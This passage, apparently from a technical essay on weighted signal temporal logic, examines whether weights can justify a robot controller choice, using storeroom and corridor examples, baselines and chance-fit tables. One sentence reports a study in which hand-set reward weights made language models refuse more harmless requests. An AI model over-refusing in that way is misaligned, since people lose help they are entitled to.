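Soundness means that no weights can make a collision optimal if some available controller avoids collisions and meets the other requirements. This is the strongest reply to the objection that weights justify a controller already chosen, because it limits what even a dishonest designer can do with them. It covers only the requirements in the formula, though, so the designer could still leave one out or loosen a threshold. When no available controller satisfies the formula, soundness excludes nothing, and the choice of weights can matter most.

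Unweighted scores are not neutral, because the choice of units or thresholds can change which controller scores highest. With both distances in metres, controller 2 scores highest. If the engineer measures the distance to people in feet and the distance to shelves in metres, controller 3 scores highest, with 0.33 against controller 2's 0.25. Raising the required distance from shelves by 0.7 metres also puts controller 3 first, with a score of 0.1, because the other two then violate the formula.

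Optimization theory has a general version of this point. De Weer and colleagues compare weighted sums with Pascoletti and Serafini's method, which fixes the weights and moves a reference point instead. This method can also reach every weakly efficient solution. In STL, the thresholds act as the reference point, so a designer who can adjust them freely can make any undominated controller optimal without using weights.

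Weights still differ from thresholds and units. Changing a threshold changes which signals satisfy the formula, so a tester can detect it with a pass-or-fail check, while changing the weights leaves every verdict the same. Most engineers also take their units from convention and their thresholds from a regulation or a datasheet, before anyone has a controller to defend. A formula with 64 free weights also leaves much more room for adjustment than two choices of unit.

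**Others can inspect and dispute a declared weight.** The weights that justify controller 3 are 10 for the person and 1.25 for the shelf. Under the product rule, a margin of 0.1 metres to a person then counts the same as a margin of 0.8 metres to a shelf. A safety reviewer can reject that equivalence without running a simulation. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so whoever proposes them must still defend the trade-offs they imply.

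This reply works best when a formula has few weights and the designer names the scoring rule and the units. If the formula has several layers of operators, the reviewer would have to compare base weights instead.

**New comparisons can test learned weights.** Weights fitted to some of a person's judgements also predict how that person will judge other signals, and those predictions can be wrong. For example, in the corridor with 0.9 metres to spare, controller 3's weights make the robot leave 0.1 metres for the person and 0.8 for the shelf. If the designer objects to that plan, the weights did not describe the designer's priorities, even though they made controller 3 optimal in the storeroom.

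### Weights fixed before anyone sees the controller

The simplest evidence of intent is a record showing that the designer set the weights before seeing the controller they produced. The designer can write down the scoring rule, units and weights, then compute the controller and report it, whatever the result. If the controller is unacceptable, the designer can change the weights, but the record should show how many versions came before.

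In practice, people often adjust weights while watching behaviour. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) studied 11 reinforcement learning practitioners who tuned the reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They could keep changing the weights and rewatching trajectory clips until they were satisfied. The participants were told beforehand that a domain expert gave priority to touching down on the target pad, so their tuning was not after-the-fact justification. Tuning towards a stated goal is reasonable, but the goal has to be recorded, because the final weights would look the same if the practitioner had just liked one of the trajectories.

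If nobody recorded how the weights were chosen, testing them in a new scenario is a useful substitute, because weights chosen to justify one controller in one room may not produce acceptable behaviour in another.

### Accuracy on new comparisons, against two baselines

A test of learned weights needs comparisons that the learner has not used and at least two baselines. The unweighted score shows how well the formula predicts the person's answers without weights. Weights that a designer sets by hand before seeing the data show whether learning improves on expert judgement. If the learned weights predict new comparisons no better than either baseline, their fit to the training answers is weak evidence of what the person wants.

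High agreement after fitting can be misleading. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote reward functions for an agent in a racing game. Nearly all of them, including those that led to poor driving, could be reweighted to correlate almost perfectly, on recorded trajectories, with a reward that led to good driving. But retraining agents with refitted weights did not always produce good driving.

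Test comparisons help show which method is better only where the methods disagree. Suppose learned weights and the unweighted score rank four of 15 test pairs differently, and the learned weights are right on all four. If neither method were better, this would still happen one time in 16. An experimenter can get more evidence from the same number of questions by choosing pairs that the two scores rank differently.

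The driving study came closest to this test because Karagulle and colleagues also computed the accuracy of the unweighted STL score. They conclude that random sampling finds weights that improve on it. However, they plot the unweighted results for only four of the eight participants, leave the unweighted results out of the averages, and have no baseline with weights set by a designer. The Formula 1 study has neither an unweighted baseline nor one with designer-set weights.

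No published wSTL study seems to compare learned, designer-set and unweighted scores on the same held-out judgements, although the literature is scattered and such a study may exist. The comparison is feasible, since *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) makes part of it outside temporal logic. It compares fitted weights with equally spaced, hand-set weights in a reward for training language models to handle unsafe requests. The hand-set weights generally made the models refuse more harmless requests, but could also make the models safer. Which weights are better therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters, which fitting does not determine.

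### How many answers the weights could fit by chance

A perfect fit is evidence only if the formula could easily have failed to fit. For two requirements joined by "and", the ranking of any two satisfying signals changes at most once as the ratio of the weights rises. With P comparisons between such signals, the formula can therefore produce at most P + 1 of the 2<sup>P</sup> possible sets of answers.

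| Comparisons | Possible sets of answers | Most that one ratio can fit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 1.1% |

If someone answered five questions at random, some ratio could fit all five answers up to 19% of the time. With ten questions, this falls to about 1%. Formulas with more weights can usually fit more sets of answers and so need more comparisons.

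An experimenter can measure this by replacing the real answers with random ones and refitting the weights. If the method fits random answers almost as well as real ones, its training accuracy is not evidence of a preference. Karagulle and colleagues did something similar in the robot experiment when they reversed all five answers, but they do not report how many answers each set of weights fitted. If the formula fitted both the original and the reversed answers perfectly, neither fit would be evidence that the weights describe the person.

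### The range of weights that gives the same controller

In the storeroom, let q be the shelf's weight divided by the person's. With a person weight of 1, the product rule gives these scores:

- Controller 1: the smaller of 0.8 and 0.1q
- Controller 2: the smaller of 0.25 and 0.25q
- Controller 3: the smaller of 0.1 and 0.8q

Controller 2 overtakes controller 3 when 0.25q exceeds 0.1, at q = 0.4. Controller 1 overtakes controller 2 when 0.1q exceeds 0.25, at q = 2.5, so controller 2 is optimal for every ratio from 0.4 to 2.5. A designer who declared equal weights could be wrong about their ratio by up to a factor of 2.5 in either direction without changing the choice. If both weights were drawn at random between 0 and 1, controller 2 would be optimal 60% of the time and each of the others 20%.

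The range can be much narrower. If controller 2 had margins of 0.11 on both requirements, it would still be undominated, but it would be optimal only for ratios between 0.91 and 1.1. Someone defending that controller would have to explain why the ratio must be so close to 1. A narrow range does not prove that the weights were chosen after the controller, but few people could claim to know their own priorities as precisely as the justification requires.

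When plans vary continuously, every ratio of weights can give a slightly different plan, so the designer has to choose how much difference to tolerate. In the corridor with 0.9 metres to spare, weights of 4 for the person and 2 for the shelf give the person a margin of 0.3 metres under the product rule. That margin stays within 5 centimetres of 0.3 metres when the ratio of the shelf's weight to the person's is between 0.38 and 0.64.

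Researchers outside wSTL have published ranges of weights that work. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied the reward weights for simulated arm movements. In a tracking task, any bonus weight between 0.125 and 1 gave good performance and plausible movement. It concludes that designers do not need a very specific set of weights, although too large an effort weight can make the task fail.

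A controller that is optimal over a wide range of weights is easier to defend, but an observer can infer less about the exact weights from it. Controller 1 is optimal at a ratio of 3 and at a ratio of 3,000, so an observer who sees someone choose it can infer only that the ratio is probably above 2.5. Kaya and Maurer use this effect to save computation. For two costs, they find an "essential interval" of weights that is enough to produce the whole front.

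### When a weighted score is worth using

The unweighted score is easier to defend when every requirement has a natural threshold, the units are comparable and some controller satisfies the formula. It has no weights to tune, and when all the predicates measure distance, its value is a distance that the designer can compare with the expected disturbance. If the result is unsatisfactory, the designer can often adjust a threshold, a change that others can check.

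Weights are worth adding when the designer prefers early arrival or has to choose which requirement to break. A few are enough for either purpose. Without weights, the units and thresholds the designer happened to use would determine which requirement is broken in a conflict.

Weights become less convincing as a record of intent as their number grows. A designer can declare one discount rate and three requirement weights, a reviewer can question them, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to test them. Hundreds of independent time weights fitted to the answers from a dozen comparisons may still give a useful controller, and soundness still protects the written requirements. But those weights should not be used to explain why the controller behaves as it does, because many other sets of weights would probably fit the same answers.
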